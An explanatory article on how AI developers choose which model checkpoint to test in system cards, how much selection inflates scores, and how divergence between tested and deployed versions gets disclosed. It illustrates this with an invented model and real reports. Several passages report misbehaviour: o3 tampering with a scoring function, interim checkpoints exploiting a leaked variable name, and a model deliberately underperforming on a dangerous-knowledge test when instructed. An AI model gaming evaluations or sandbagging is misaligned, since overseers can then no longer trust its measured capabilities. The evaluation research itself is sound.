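# Selecting Representative Model Checkpoints in AI Evaluation Reports and Disclosing Divergence

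## What a model name covers, and what "representative" can mean

Companies that build large AI models usually publish test results when they release one, such as the share of programming problems it solved, how often it refused dangerous requests, and how much it could help someone build a weapon. They report these results under the model's name, but that name covers many versions. A developer saves copies of a model at different points in training, called checkpoints, and sells the finished model in several forms that can behave differently. The developer therefore has to select a representative checkpoint to test, and readers have to judge how far its results hold for the version they use. A difference between the tested version and a deployed version, in make-up or in measured behaviour, is called a divergence, and readers depend on the developer to disclose it.

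### From a training run to a product

Take an invented model, Marlow 2. Its developer is invented too, and so is every figure attached to it.

A model's weights are the many billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts them in a very large number of small steps. Marlow 2's developer saves a copy of the weights every few days, both to guard against crashes and to track the model's progress, and ends up with forty of these checkpoints. (Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls them "snapshots".) The early checkpoints can continue a text fluently but hardly follow instructions. From about the thirtieth on, the developer trains the model to act as an assistant, which includes declining harmful requests, and the checkpoints begin to resemble the model customers will use.

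The developer also makes a separate branch, a helpful-only version that it will never sell. It takes a late checkpoint and trains it to follow instructions, but leaves out refusals and other harmlessness training. The developer uses this version for measurement, because testers can learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses every question about them. On the main branch, the developer chooses checkpoint 40 as its release candidate, the checkpoint it intends to deploy. If a test result is bad, the developer may train the model further and choose a new candidate.

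On release day, outside programmers get checkpoint 40 through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to the model and receive text back. The model name they enter may be an alias, which the developer can later point to a newer checkpoint. The general public gets the same weights in a chat product, with the developer's instructions and filters added. The developer also sells Marlow 2 Small, which has fewer weights, comes from a separate training run and costs less to use. All of these carry the Marlow 2 name and form a model family, meaning the models and configurations that a developer sells under one name or generation.

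The release comes with a system card, a report in which the developer describes the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. Some developers call theirs a model card or a model report. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026), an essay from The AI Research Center, argues for keeping the names distinct, with a model card describing a model, a system card describing the whole system that people use (sometimes several models and a router that sends each request to one of them), and an evaluation report recording a particular test. Developers have no common standard for these labels, as the essay concedes, so a report's title is a poor guide to what was tested.

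Several kinds of reader rely on these documents. Review teams at companies considering buying access want to know whether the results apply to the product on offer. Risk assessors want to know how much harm the model could do. Regulators also have an interest, and Anthropic, for example, lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice among the regimes it has to satisfy. Outsiders seldom have access to a helpful-only version or to earlier checkpoints, so the card is their only source for much of the evidence.

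### Weights and configuration

One Marlow 2 can differ from another in its weights, through more training, different training or a different size. It can also differ in its configuration, which is everything around fixed weights that affects behaviour. Configuration includes the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's words), reasoning effort (a setting for how much computation the model uses before it answers) and the tools the model may use. It also includes the harness, the software that gives the model those tools, manages its context (the text it has in view) and runs it through a task. Safeguards, which block or limit harmful use, can be in the weights, as with refusal training, or in the configuration, as with a classifier, a separate program that scans requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones.

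Changing the weights can change a score greatly. Suppose the developer puts 200 questions about hazardous virology to the helpful-only version, which gets 150 right, or 75%. Checkpoint 40 refuses 90 of the 200 and gets 82 of the remaining 110 right, so it scores 41%. On the questions it attempts, it is right about three-quarters of the time, as the helpful-only version is. Refusal training has nearly halved the score, but these figures give no sign that it removed any knowledge. Anyone who saw only the 41% would greatly underestimate what the model knows.

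Configuration can also change a model's results, even when the weights stay the same. Checkpoint 40 solves 72% of a set of programming tasks at high reasoning effort, in a harness that lets it run its code and try again. It solves 63% in the chat product, at medium effort and without that harness. Real models show similar effects. Anthropic found that safety instructions in its chat product's system prompt improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests, compared with the API and no system prompt.

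Often both things change at once, and then it takes some work to say which of them did what. Write $s(w,c)$ for the score of weights $w$ in configuration $c$. Say the system card gives the programming score of checkpoint 38 in the high-effort configuration, 74%, while most users get checkpoint 40 in chat, at 63%. To break down the gap of eleven points, the developer can swap the weights and then the configuration:

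$$s(38,\text{high})-s(40,\text{chat})=\underbrace{[s(38,\text{high})-s(40,\text{high})]}_{74-72\,=\,2}+\underbrace{[s(40,\text{high})-s(40,\text{chat})]}_{72-63\,=\,9}$$

Another option is to swap the configuration before the weights. If checkpoint 38 would have scored 66% in chat, the configuration then accounts for eight points of the gap and the weights for three. In the other order, the weights account for two points, because the last stretch of training lowered the model's score slightly more in chat than at high effort. The difference between the two orders is small here but could be larger in other cases. A reader who has only the 74% and 63% scores can't do either calculation.

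The distinction between configuration and weights matters to API customers. They can often undo a difference in configuration by raising the reasoning effort or writing a better system prompt, but they can't undo a difference in weights that the developer keeps private.

Here is the family on release day, with the helpful-only version added for comparison:

| Version and configuration | Programming tasks solved | Virology questions answered correctly | Share of use |
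|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version, high effort with harness | 70% | 75% | none |
| Checkpoint 40, API, high effort with harness | 72% | 41% | 15% |
| Checkpoint 40, chat product | 63% | 6% | 75% |
| Marlow 2 Small, chat product | 39% | 4% | 10% |

### Kruskal and Mosteller on a slippery word

People have used "representative" to mean several different things, so asking for the representative row doesn't settle which row should stand for Marlow 2. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on the word in the *International Statistical Review*, three in 1979 and one in 1980. The first three cover its use in non-scientific writing, the sciences, and statistics, and the fourth covers the history of the idea. Fienberg, Stigler and Tanur (2007), in *The William Kruskal Legacy*, describe the series as an account of how probability sampling grew out of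 a loose and ill-defined notion of representativeness.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, list six uses of "representative" from the 1979 surveys. The word can be unsupported praise for the data, or it can mean that no selective force shaped the sample. It can also mean a miniature of the population, with every group in its right proportion; a typical or ideal specimen; or a sample that covers the population's variety. Some authors use it as a placeholder for a sampling method that they specify later.

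Statisticians still disagree about whether to keep the word "representative". Andrew Gelman (2023), answering a reader on his blog, doubted that any formal definition exists. He suggested that a sample is representative if we could usefully use it to represent the population, so whether a sample qualifies depends on its use. A sampling specialist objected in the comments that the word sounds technical and works like a seal of approval but has no agreed meaning, while terms such as "stratified sample with proportionate allocation" describe what the researcher did. Gelman replied that representativeness is a useful ideal, even though no sample fully meets it.

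The objection has some force for model reports, because much of the statistical theory behind the word doesn't apply to them. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, recount how a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman moved the term "representative" from the sample to the sampling method. A good method performs well on average over many random draws, even if a particular draw turns out badly. The developer chose checkpoint 40 deliberately, so there are no random draws to average over. A single model also can't be a miniature with the right proportions. Of the meanings Kruskal and Mosteller list, the typical specimen and the covering set transfer most easily to models. Testing a product that is about to go on sale requires two more meanings that are not on their list. The tested version may be identical to the deployed one, or it may be a bounding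 case.

### Identical, typical, bounding, covering

A tested version is *identical* to a deployed version when both the weights and the configuration are the same. This is the strongest of the four relations because it requires no inference from one version to the other, but it is also the narrowest. A test of checkpoint 40 through the API at high effort covers only that row, and three quarters of Marlow 2's use falls under another row. Equal scores do not establish identity, since two different checkpoints could both solve 63% of the tasks. To confirm identity, outsiders need a chain of custody, which is a link they can check between the version testers evaluated and the version the developer serves.

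A version is *typical* of the family when its results are close to those that most use of the family would give. For programming, that is the chat product at 63%. An average weighted by use is another option, but it comes to 62%, which no product in the family scores. Bethlehem (2009), in *The rise of survey sampling*, traces the idea of typicality to Adolphe Quetelet, the nineteenth-century statistician who imagined an "average man" with the true mean value of every characteristic. Later in the century, survey researchers applied the idea by collecting information only on typical people and avoiding extreme ones. That approach may do little harm when the question is about ordinary performance, but it leaves out the cases that matter most when the question is about danger.

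A *bounding case* is a version that the developer tests because it expects it to be the most capable or the most dangerous. It doesn't have to resemble the other versions. The developer claims that its score is an upper bound, meaning that $s(b)\ge s(x)$ for every version and configuration $x$ in the family, where $b$ is the bounding case. The helpful-only version fits on virology, where it scores 75% and no other version comes close. It doesn't fit on programming, where it solves 70% and the API version solves 72%. A bound therefore holds for only one measure at a time. It also rests more on argument than on data, because developers test a bounding case to avoid testing everything else. The developer has to believe, for example, that refusal training only hides ability and that a smaller sibling knows less. A stronger harness six months later could also raise scores above the bound without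 any change to the weights.

With a *covering set*, the developer tests at least one version from every part of the family that differs in a way that matters, rather than a single representative, and does not try to match their shares of use. This shows the family's spread well but gives a poor picture of its average. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard stress this tension between coverage and proportion, and Marlow 2 is a small example. The unweighted average of its three products on programming is 58%, four points below the average weighted by use, because Marlow 2 Small makes up a third of the set but only a tenth of the use.

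Calling a checkpoint representative also requires deciding which differences matter. Chasalow and Levy point out that no sample can match its population on every variable, because nobody can check every variable and the match would also have to hold for all their combinations. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research (2020)* notes that a sample can be representative on one parameter but not on another. For example, the chat version of checkpoint 40 represents Marlow 2 Small fairly well on virology, where they score 6% and 4%, but very poorly on programming, where their scores are 24 points apart.

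### Which one to test depends on the claim

A buyer who wants a programming assistant for its staff needs to know how the model typically performs in the way they will use it. If the staff will work in the chat product, the useful number is 63%. The 72% figure is accurate but would mislead the buyer, unless it plans to use the API with a comparable harness.

The risk assessor reads the same table differently. The chat product's 6% on virology suggests that the safeguards work, but it applies only while they hold. Someone might find a wording that gets past the classifier and the refusals, or steal the weights and train the refusals away. For that worst case the assessor wants the bounding figure of 75%, even though it greatly overstates what an ordinary user would get. If the developer had run the virology test only on the typical version, the assessor could not have judged the worst case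 from the card.

An auditor may want to know only whether customers are using the model that the developer tested, whatever its scores. For that purpose, a record of weights and configuration is more useful than another benchmark. If the developer claims that *every* Marlow 2 product refuses some kind of request, it should test at least a covering set, since one product that complies makes the claim false.

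A score of 72% looks the same whether it comes from a typical version or from the best of forty. The commenter on Gelman's blog quoted the statistician Alan Stuart's remark that nobody can tell from examining a sample whether it is free from selection bias. Kruskal and Mosteller would let authors say "representative" only if they also specified the sampling method. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard would have them state the population and the purpose as well. For a model report, the purpose is probably more useful than the method, because the method is usually just somebody's decision. For Marlow 2, it could be enough to state that the developer tested checkpoint 40 in the chat configuration because most people use the model there, and that the same weights score nine points higher on programming through the API at high effort.

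## Which checkpoint developers test and report

The simplest rule is to report the final checkpoint and label every exception. Anthropic follows this rule in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, where all evaluations come from the final snapshot with its safeguards unless the card specifies otherwise. Its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 used much the same rule and added that the final snapshot was the publicly available version. A reader can therefore assume that an unlabelled score came from the weights customers get, and need only check the configuration.

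The exceptions matter most in tests for dangerous capabilities. For Opus 5, Anthropic tested whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. The fully trained model refused the tasks, so its results didn't show whether it could do them. A helpful-only version attempted them and performed well below the level such a campaign would need. In the Opus 4.6 card, many of the dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest, and some examples of the model's behaviour come from earlier snapshots. A coding score in one chapter and a biology score in another may therefore come from different sets of weights.

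### Testing several snapshots and keeping the highest score

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots that had gone through broad safety training, several helpful-only snapshots, and the final release candidate. No snapshot was best at everything. Some did better on tests involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others on tests involving cyberattacks or autonomous work. Anthropic had seen the same pattern in earlier Claude 4 models. It included every snapshot's scores in its final assessment, which it called a conservative approach.

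To see what this does, suppose the developer of Marlow 2, the invented model from the previous section, had made three helpful-only versions from different late checkpoints:

| Helpful-only version made from | Virology questions | Cyberattack tasks | Autonomous research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 35 | 75% | 44% | 30% |
| Checkpoint 37 | 71% | 52% | 31% |
| Checkpoint 39 | 68% | 49% | 36% |
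| Highest score | 75% | 52% | 36% |

No single version has all the scores in the bottom row. That is easier to defend in a risk assessment than in a product description, where it would be a serious fault. If checkpoint 35 could answer 75% of the virology questions, the knowledge is probably still in checkpoint 40, and an attacker with a better prompt or a little extra training might bring it back. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, but Anthropic accepts some overestimation here because underestimating a dangerous model is worse.

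Reporting the maximum score across checkpoints would be self-serving in a chapter on ordinary ability, where high scores make the developer look good. Marlow 2's checkpoint 38 solves 74% of the programming tasks and checkpoint 40 solves 72%, so a developer that reported the maximum would advertise 74% for a model that nobody can buy. The same rule is cautious in the chapter on dangerous capabilities, where high scores are inconvenient for the developer. It therefore makes sense that Anthropic uses the final snapshot by default and the maximum for many dangerous capabilities.

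In both cards, Anthropic bases the risk decision on the release candidate together with the trend across earlier snapshots, not on the highest score alone. Suppose a biology test has a danger threshold of 65%, and Marlow 2's checkpoints 34, 36 and 38 score 48%, 54% and 60%, but checkpoint 40, the release candidate, scores 52%. The candidate is 13 points under the threshold, and the highest score is 5 points under. But a straight line through the first three scores reaches 66% at checkpoint 40, just over the threshold, so the developer has to find out why the candidate scored below the trend. The last stretch of training may have reduced the model's ability in biology, or it may have made the model refuse more often, in which case the ability is probably intact.

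Neither card's description of the process includes a formula for weighing the candidate against the trend, so Anthropic's decision-makers have a good deal of discretion. The description in the Opus 5 card also doesn't repeat the earlier statement about pooling the scores of every snapshot, so an unlabelled danger score in that card may not be a maximum.

The choice of snapshot matters only as far as benchmark scores determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and sometimes they don't. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Opus 4.6's benchmark scores were roughly at the level where Anthropic could no longer easily use them to rule this out. Anthropic still ruled it out, mainly because of qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could fully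 do such a job. A benchmark score from another snapshot would hardly have changed that decision.

### Why testers get early checkpoints

A company that wants to release its model soon after training ends has little time to test the final checkpoint. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, describes developers producing their reports on aggressive commercial schedules, with in-house teams and outside evaluators under intense time pressure. Testers can start earlier by using a checkpoint from before the end of training.

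Some tests are also much harder to repeat than others. A developer can fairly easily rerun an automated benchmark on every new snapshot, but not an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people with a task, or weeks of attacks by outside experts. Anthropic counts both kinds of evidence in its risk process, and it may leave out the most laborious tests for models that don't advance the frontier. Results from more laborious tests seem more likely to come from a checkpoint that the developer has since trained further.

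According to the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints of the two reasoning models, which it released in April 2025, as well as the final launch candidates. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, evaluated earlier checkpoints over 15 days. It estimated that o3 could complete tasks about an hour and a half long with 50% reliability. It also detected o3 trying to cheat in roughly 1% of its attempts. In one task, which was to speed up code for a graphics chip, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 runs.

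OpenAI reports these figures as o3's, although they describe a checkpoint from before the release. The 1% would be too high for the released model if OpenAI had since trained out some of the cheating, and the hour and a half would be too low if it had made the model more capable. Readers can't tell whether an early result is too high or too low without knowing what changed between that checkpoint and the release.

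In another test of the same models, OpenAI asked red teamers, people who try to provoke unsafe behaviour, to compare the answers that o1, GPT-4o and near-final checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini gave about images. The red teamers received several checkpoints of each new model during the exercise, and OpenAI pooled each model's results. The safety rating for o3 therefore does not describe any single checkpoint, and it would not show whether one was much less safe than the others.

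Early testing has advantages beyond saving time. According to OpenAI's summary of METR's work, tests of a fully trained model support only limited safety assurances, and testing during development may be important for stronger ones. One reason is that a model can do harm before its release, while the developer's own staff are using it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that can block internal use. A period of restricted deployment follows, which tests of the final snapshot could not cover, before OpenAI makes Astra models more broadly available to its staff as coding agents.

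Early checkpoints can also expose faults in a test. In one OpenAI protein test, the model had to find the true binders among five candidates without being told how many of them were true. Some interim checkpoints of Astra inferred that there was exactly one from a variable name in the test environment that included "single_true". OpenAI cites this among its reasons for retiring the test.

Outside testers can still run out of time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, could not complete its agentic tests of how well people can monitor Astra, and it said that limited testing time restricted the depth of its analysis. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested both a pre-release checkpoint and a helpful-only checkpoint of Astra. The pre-release checkpoint scored 57.8% on VCT, a virology test, after a correction for refusals. The helpful-only checkpoint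 reached 83% of published performance when reproducing biological AI models from research papers. OpenAI states which checkpoint produced each figure, so readers can at least tell the results apart.

### Carrying results over, and the dispute about o1

If training continues after a checkpoint is tested, the developer can repeat the tests on the release version or argue that the earlier results still apply. OpenAI's release of o1 in December 2024 started a public dispute about results from an older checkpoint.

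In the o1 card, o1 often scored worse than o1-preview, the earlier model it was supposed to improve on. Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, suspected that OpenAI had compressed the model's weights too far or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that OpenAI hadn't run some of the benchmarks on the release version. OpenAI had run its preparedness evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities, on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. Roon insisted that the released o1 beat the preview "in every meaningful way".

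Another user asked why OpenAI didn't test the current version and revise the card. Roon answered that progress was so fast that the company had to write more of these cards, and that the preparedness evaluations were meant more to certify that a model isn't dangerous than to show off what it can do.

In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz collected this exchange and criticized the card. He had already drafted a review when he learned that much of the data came from a weaker checkpoint, and he had to rewrite it. His main objection was that OpenAI had published the results alongside o1 as if they were o1's, and had used them as the check on whether o1 was safe to release. On December 11 he asked OpenAI which parts of the card described the released model, and two days later he still had no substantive answer. He assumed METR had tested the final o1 because METR's results looked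 strong, but he couldn't tell which version the outside red teamers had compared with GPT-4o.

Roon's point about certification has something to it. A developer that wants to show that a model is below a danger threshold $T$ doesn't need the exact score of the released version. It needs the tested score, plus the largest gain that later training could plausibly have added, to stay under the threshold:

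$$s(\text{tested})+\Delta_{\max}<T$$

With a threshold of 65% and a near-final score of 40%, the developer can apply that result to the final checkpoint if it is confident that the final checkpoint would score less than 25 points higher. With a near-final score of 60%, it has to rule out a gain of 5 points, and rerunning the test is probably easier than justifying that claim.

For o1, the argument depended on how much the later training could have added. Roon described the change as better instruction following, which isn't very reassuring, because that can raise scores a lot on tasks that a model fails through clumsy mistakes. Mowshowitz quotes METR's estimate that around 70% of o1's observed failures in its tests were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. If a model solves 40% of its tasks, 70% of its failures are spurious, and better instruction following fixes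 half of those, its score rises by 21 points ($0.6\times0.7\times0.5$), to 61%, without the model learning any new biology or programming. A developer could check for this by running both versions on a shared benchmark, which is one of the methods McCaslin and colleagues suggest for estimating the difference.

Mowshowitz also complained that the error understates risk. OpenAI described its preparedness results as a lower bound on risk, since further training or better prompting could bring out more ability. But deciding that a model is safe requires an upper bound, and testing a weaker checkpoint lowers the lower bound further. This doesn't prove that OpenAI put o1 in the wrong risk category. OpenAI had rated o1 medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and low for cybersecurity and model autonomy. Mowshowitz wouldn't have been surprised if o1 deserved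 medium in more areas, but he would have been surprised by a high rating.

When OpenAI compared o3 with o1 in the o3 card, it took the values for live models such as o1 from their latest versions, and warned that these values could differ slightly from those at launch. It gives a similar warning in the Astra card. The name o1 could therefore refer to three sets of weights: the early checkpoint in o1's own card, the version OpenAI released in December 2024, and the version it was serving by the time of the o3 card.

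### Whether a helpful-only version is really the upper bound

OpenAI uses a helpful-only version of Astra for its most demanding biology tests because it has trained its models to refuse many biology requests. If harmlessness training makes a model less willing to do dangerous tasks without changing its ability, the helpful-only version should score at least as high as the released version on every such task.

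Safety mitigations don't always lower a model's scores. McCaslin and colleagues point out that o1 scored higher with its safety mitigations than without them on two chemical and biological tests. They suggest that fine-tuning a model to be helpful-only may damage its performance, and they take the result as a reason to test both versions.

OpenAI's results for Astra are mixed as well. In the Astra card it gives scores for both versions on four biology tests, three of them new and one that it was about to retire:

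| What the model had to predict | Threshold | Astra | Helpful-only Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| How single changes to a human protein, SHP2, affect its function | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of various mammals | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations arise as bacterial viruses and plasmids evolve together (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |
| Which of five similar proteins binds to a target (retired) | 30% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

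The helpful-only version did better on the coronavirus and mutation tests and worse on SHP2, and both versions scored zero on protein binding. Gaps of 0.03 or 0.05 may just be variation between runs, so the SHP2 result is weak evidence that helpful-only training hurt performance. Still, it shows that a developer can't assume in advance which version will score higher. The difference matters little for Astra because neither version comes close to any of the thresholds.

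A helpful-only version might fall behind for several reasons. SHP2 is a well-studied human protein, so an ordinary model may have little cause to refuse a question about it, and removing refusals would then reveal no hidden ability. The extra fine-tuning could reduce the model's skill somewhat. The developer may also have created the helpful-only version before the last stretch of training, so that it missed improvements the product received.

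OpenAI deals with the problem by reporting whichever value is closest to the threshold. In its summary table, the SHP2 score comes from the ordinary model, while the coronavirus and mutation scores, marked by a footnote, come from the helpful-only version. This is much the same rule as taking the highest score across Opus 4.6's snapshots, and nobody has to decide beforehand which version is stronger. The rule works less well for comparing models. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, scored 0.43 on the coronavirus test. Astra scored 0.45 with helpful-only weights and 0.42 with ordinary ones, so it looks slightly better than Sol in one version and slightly worse in the other.

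For its less demanding biology tests, OpenAI gets an upper figure without using a second set of weights. It tests Astra itself and counts each refusal as a correct answer. On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33% before this adjustment and 90.00% after it, so the treatment of refusals determines whether the model exceeds the 80% threshold. SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out of the total. OpenAI's percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers, and 6 mistakes, so SecureBio's method would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%.

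Counting every refusal as a success probably overestimates Astra's ability, since Astra would have got some of those questions wrong. But the direction of this error is known, whereas a helpful-only version can score higher or lower than the product.

Counting refusals as successes and testing a helpful-only version both assume that the model is trying to answer correctly. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Deliberate wrong answers look like ignorance, so counting refusals wouldn't catch them, and a helpful-only version could give them too. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't show that it would underperform without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert underperformance if the model attempted it.

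## How selection changes a score

A developer that tests several checkpoints and reports the best result usually reports a score that is too high, because the checkpoint that scores highest has probably also been lucky. This happens even when the checkpoints are equally good and nobody makes a mistake. The size of the error depends on how many checkpoints the developer tried and how noisy the test is.

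### The best of ten equal checkpoints

Suppose Marlow 2's developer has ten late checkpoints, each of which would answer 60% of an endless supply of questions correctly. The developer tests each one on 200 questions. Few will score exactly 60%, since some will meet questions that happen to suit them. The standard error, which is the typical size of this luck, depends on the true rate $p$ and the number of questions $n$:

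$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{200}}\approx3.5\text{ points}$$

With 200 questions, each score is close to $p+\sigma Z$, where $Z$ is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of $k$ scores is then $p$ plus $\sigma$ times the highest of $k$ draws. On average it exceeds the true rate by

$$c(k)\,\sigma,\qquad c(k)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\;k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz$$

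Here $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve at $z$, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the curve's area below $z$. The product $k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}$ describes one draw landing at $z$ while the other $k-1$ fall below it. The value of $c(k)$ is zero for one checkpoint, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten, so the best of ten gains about $1.54\times3.5$, or 5.3 points. The developer can therefore expect to report about 65% for a model whose true rate is 60%.

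That calculation assumes separate questions for each checkpoint, whereas developers normally reuse the same ones. If the 200 questions happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together, and this doesn't help any checkpoint to beat the others. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two checkpoints' scores. A share $\rho$ of the variance is then common to all of them, and only the remaining $1-\rho$ affects which one wins. The expected gain shrinks to

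$$c(k)\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

| Checkpoints tried | $c(k)$ | Gain with separate questions | Gain with correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.3 points | 3.8 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 6.9 points | 4.9 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 7.8 points | 5.5 points |

The first few extra checkpoints add the most to the score, and going from 27 to 50 adds less than a point. If some checkpoints really are better than others, part of the gain is real, and customers get that part as long as the developer releases the highest-scoring checkpoint.

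In a danger test, as with the Opus 4.6 snapshots, this upward error is cautious. Suppose the danger threshold is 65% and the true rate is 60%. One checkpoint has about a 7% chance of scoring above the threshold by luck, and the highest of ten has about a 54% chance if their errors are independent, so the developer will raise many false alarms. But if the true rate is 67%, a single test misses the danger about 27% of the time, while ten independent tests would almost never all miss it. In a safety test, the lowest score is the flattering one, and a developer that reports the count from the checkpoint with the fewest harmful answers understates the harm by the amount the same formula gives.

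### How much neighbouring checkpoints differ

Outsiders can rarely test a commercial model's intermediate checkpoints, but *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how much scores varied between checkpoints of open models with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Over the last 30 checkpoints of training, the scores of billion-parameter models varied within a range of 1.7 points on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The paper defines a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of the final checkpoints' scores divided by their mean.

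Noise varies a lot between benchmarks. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it was 0.3% of the mean score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, and 3.7% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. If that model averaged 60% on HumanEval, the standard deviation would be 2.2 points, and the best of ten checkpoints would score about 3.4 points above the average. If it averaged 80% on HellaSwag, the gain would be about 0.4 points. These estimates need no separate correction for shared questions, because every checkpoint answered the same ones and the measured spread already excludes the luck they had in common. The spread does include any real differences between checkpoints.

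A benchmark with more questions isn't always less noisy. Heineman and colleagues found less noise in a 300-question subset of ARC Easy, an easier set of science questions, than in a machine-written benchmark of about 30,000 questions. They studied only pretraining checkpoints, which are saved before a developer turns the model into an assistant, so the scores of release candidates may vary more or less.

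OpenAI gave a rough estimate of evaluation noise for the largest commercial models after revising some of Astra's launch scores in September 2026. It said that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact checkpoint, harness and run. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports this statement and a disclaimer on OpenAI's launch page that scores are the maximum at any reasoning effort. Taking that maximum is also a selection, so the same bias applies.

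Ten runs of a long test produce much more noise than a few points. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The first checkpoint AISI tested completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10.

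The success rate doubled, but on very few runs. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two checkpoints were equally able. With nine successes in twenty runs altogether, the probability that exactly three fall to the first checkpoint is

$$\frac{\binom{10}{3}\binom{10}{6}}{\binom{20}{9}}=\frac{120\times210}{167{,}960}\approx0.15$$

Adding the more lopsided splits in both directions gives $p\approx0.37$, so these runs alone don't show that the newer checkpoint is better or that the two are equal. With 30 runs each and the same success rates, $p$ would be about 0.04.

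Other evidence also suggests that the newer checkpoint is stronger. It was the first model to complete AISI's second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, the version Anthropic released to selected organisations in April is about seven months ahead of the trend, while an earlier internal checkpoint was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some people had concluded that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI attributes part of the disagreement over this to tests of the earlier checkpoint. AISI also concludes more generally that later iterations of a model can change estimates of what the most advanced systems can do.

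Selecting the best checkpoint can also inflate a score substantially when each checkpoint gets only ten runs. At a true success rate of 50%, the standard error over ten runs is about 16 points, so the highest score among five equally able checkpoints would be, on average, about 18 points above the true rate. AISI avoided this problem by publishing both results.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

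The best-documented dispute over selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, converts these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025 to find out which companies were testing unreleased models under aliases. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Meta had 43 in total, including variants on a separate leaderboard for images. Providers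 didn't have to publish every variant's score, so they could test many and show only the best. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

To estimate the benefit, the researchers simulated variants with an average score of 1200. The simulation results are hard to use because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Their experiment on the live site is more informative. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

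LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so their scores differ only by ordinary noise. It also called the simulation's variance arbitrary and estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, a gain it said would fade as new users voted. LMArena denied having a secret policy, saying that it had published its rules in March 2024 and that any provider could submit variants if there was capacity. It added that helping providers find their best model is a good thing.

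LMArena is right about the identical copies, but its answer doesn't resolve the complaint. If the published margins are 95% intervals, each copy's standard error was about 11 points, so a 17-point gap between two copies could easily arise by chance. A provider that can discard the lower score still benefits from that noise. With the same standard error, the best of 27 equally good variants would be expected to score about 22 points too high. LMArena's own figure of 11 points from 50 tests also fits the formula, since it implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible with more votes.

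Fresh votes remove this kind of bias. If LMArena pools them with the old votes, another 3,000 would roughly halve the 11-point gain. LMArena promised to label a score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only when a provider had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The best of exactly 10 variants would not get the label and would still gain about 8 points at the lower standard error.

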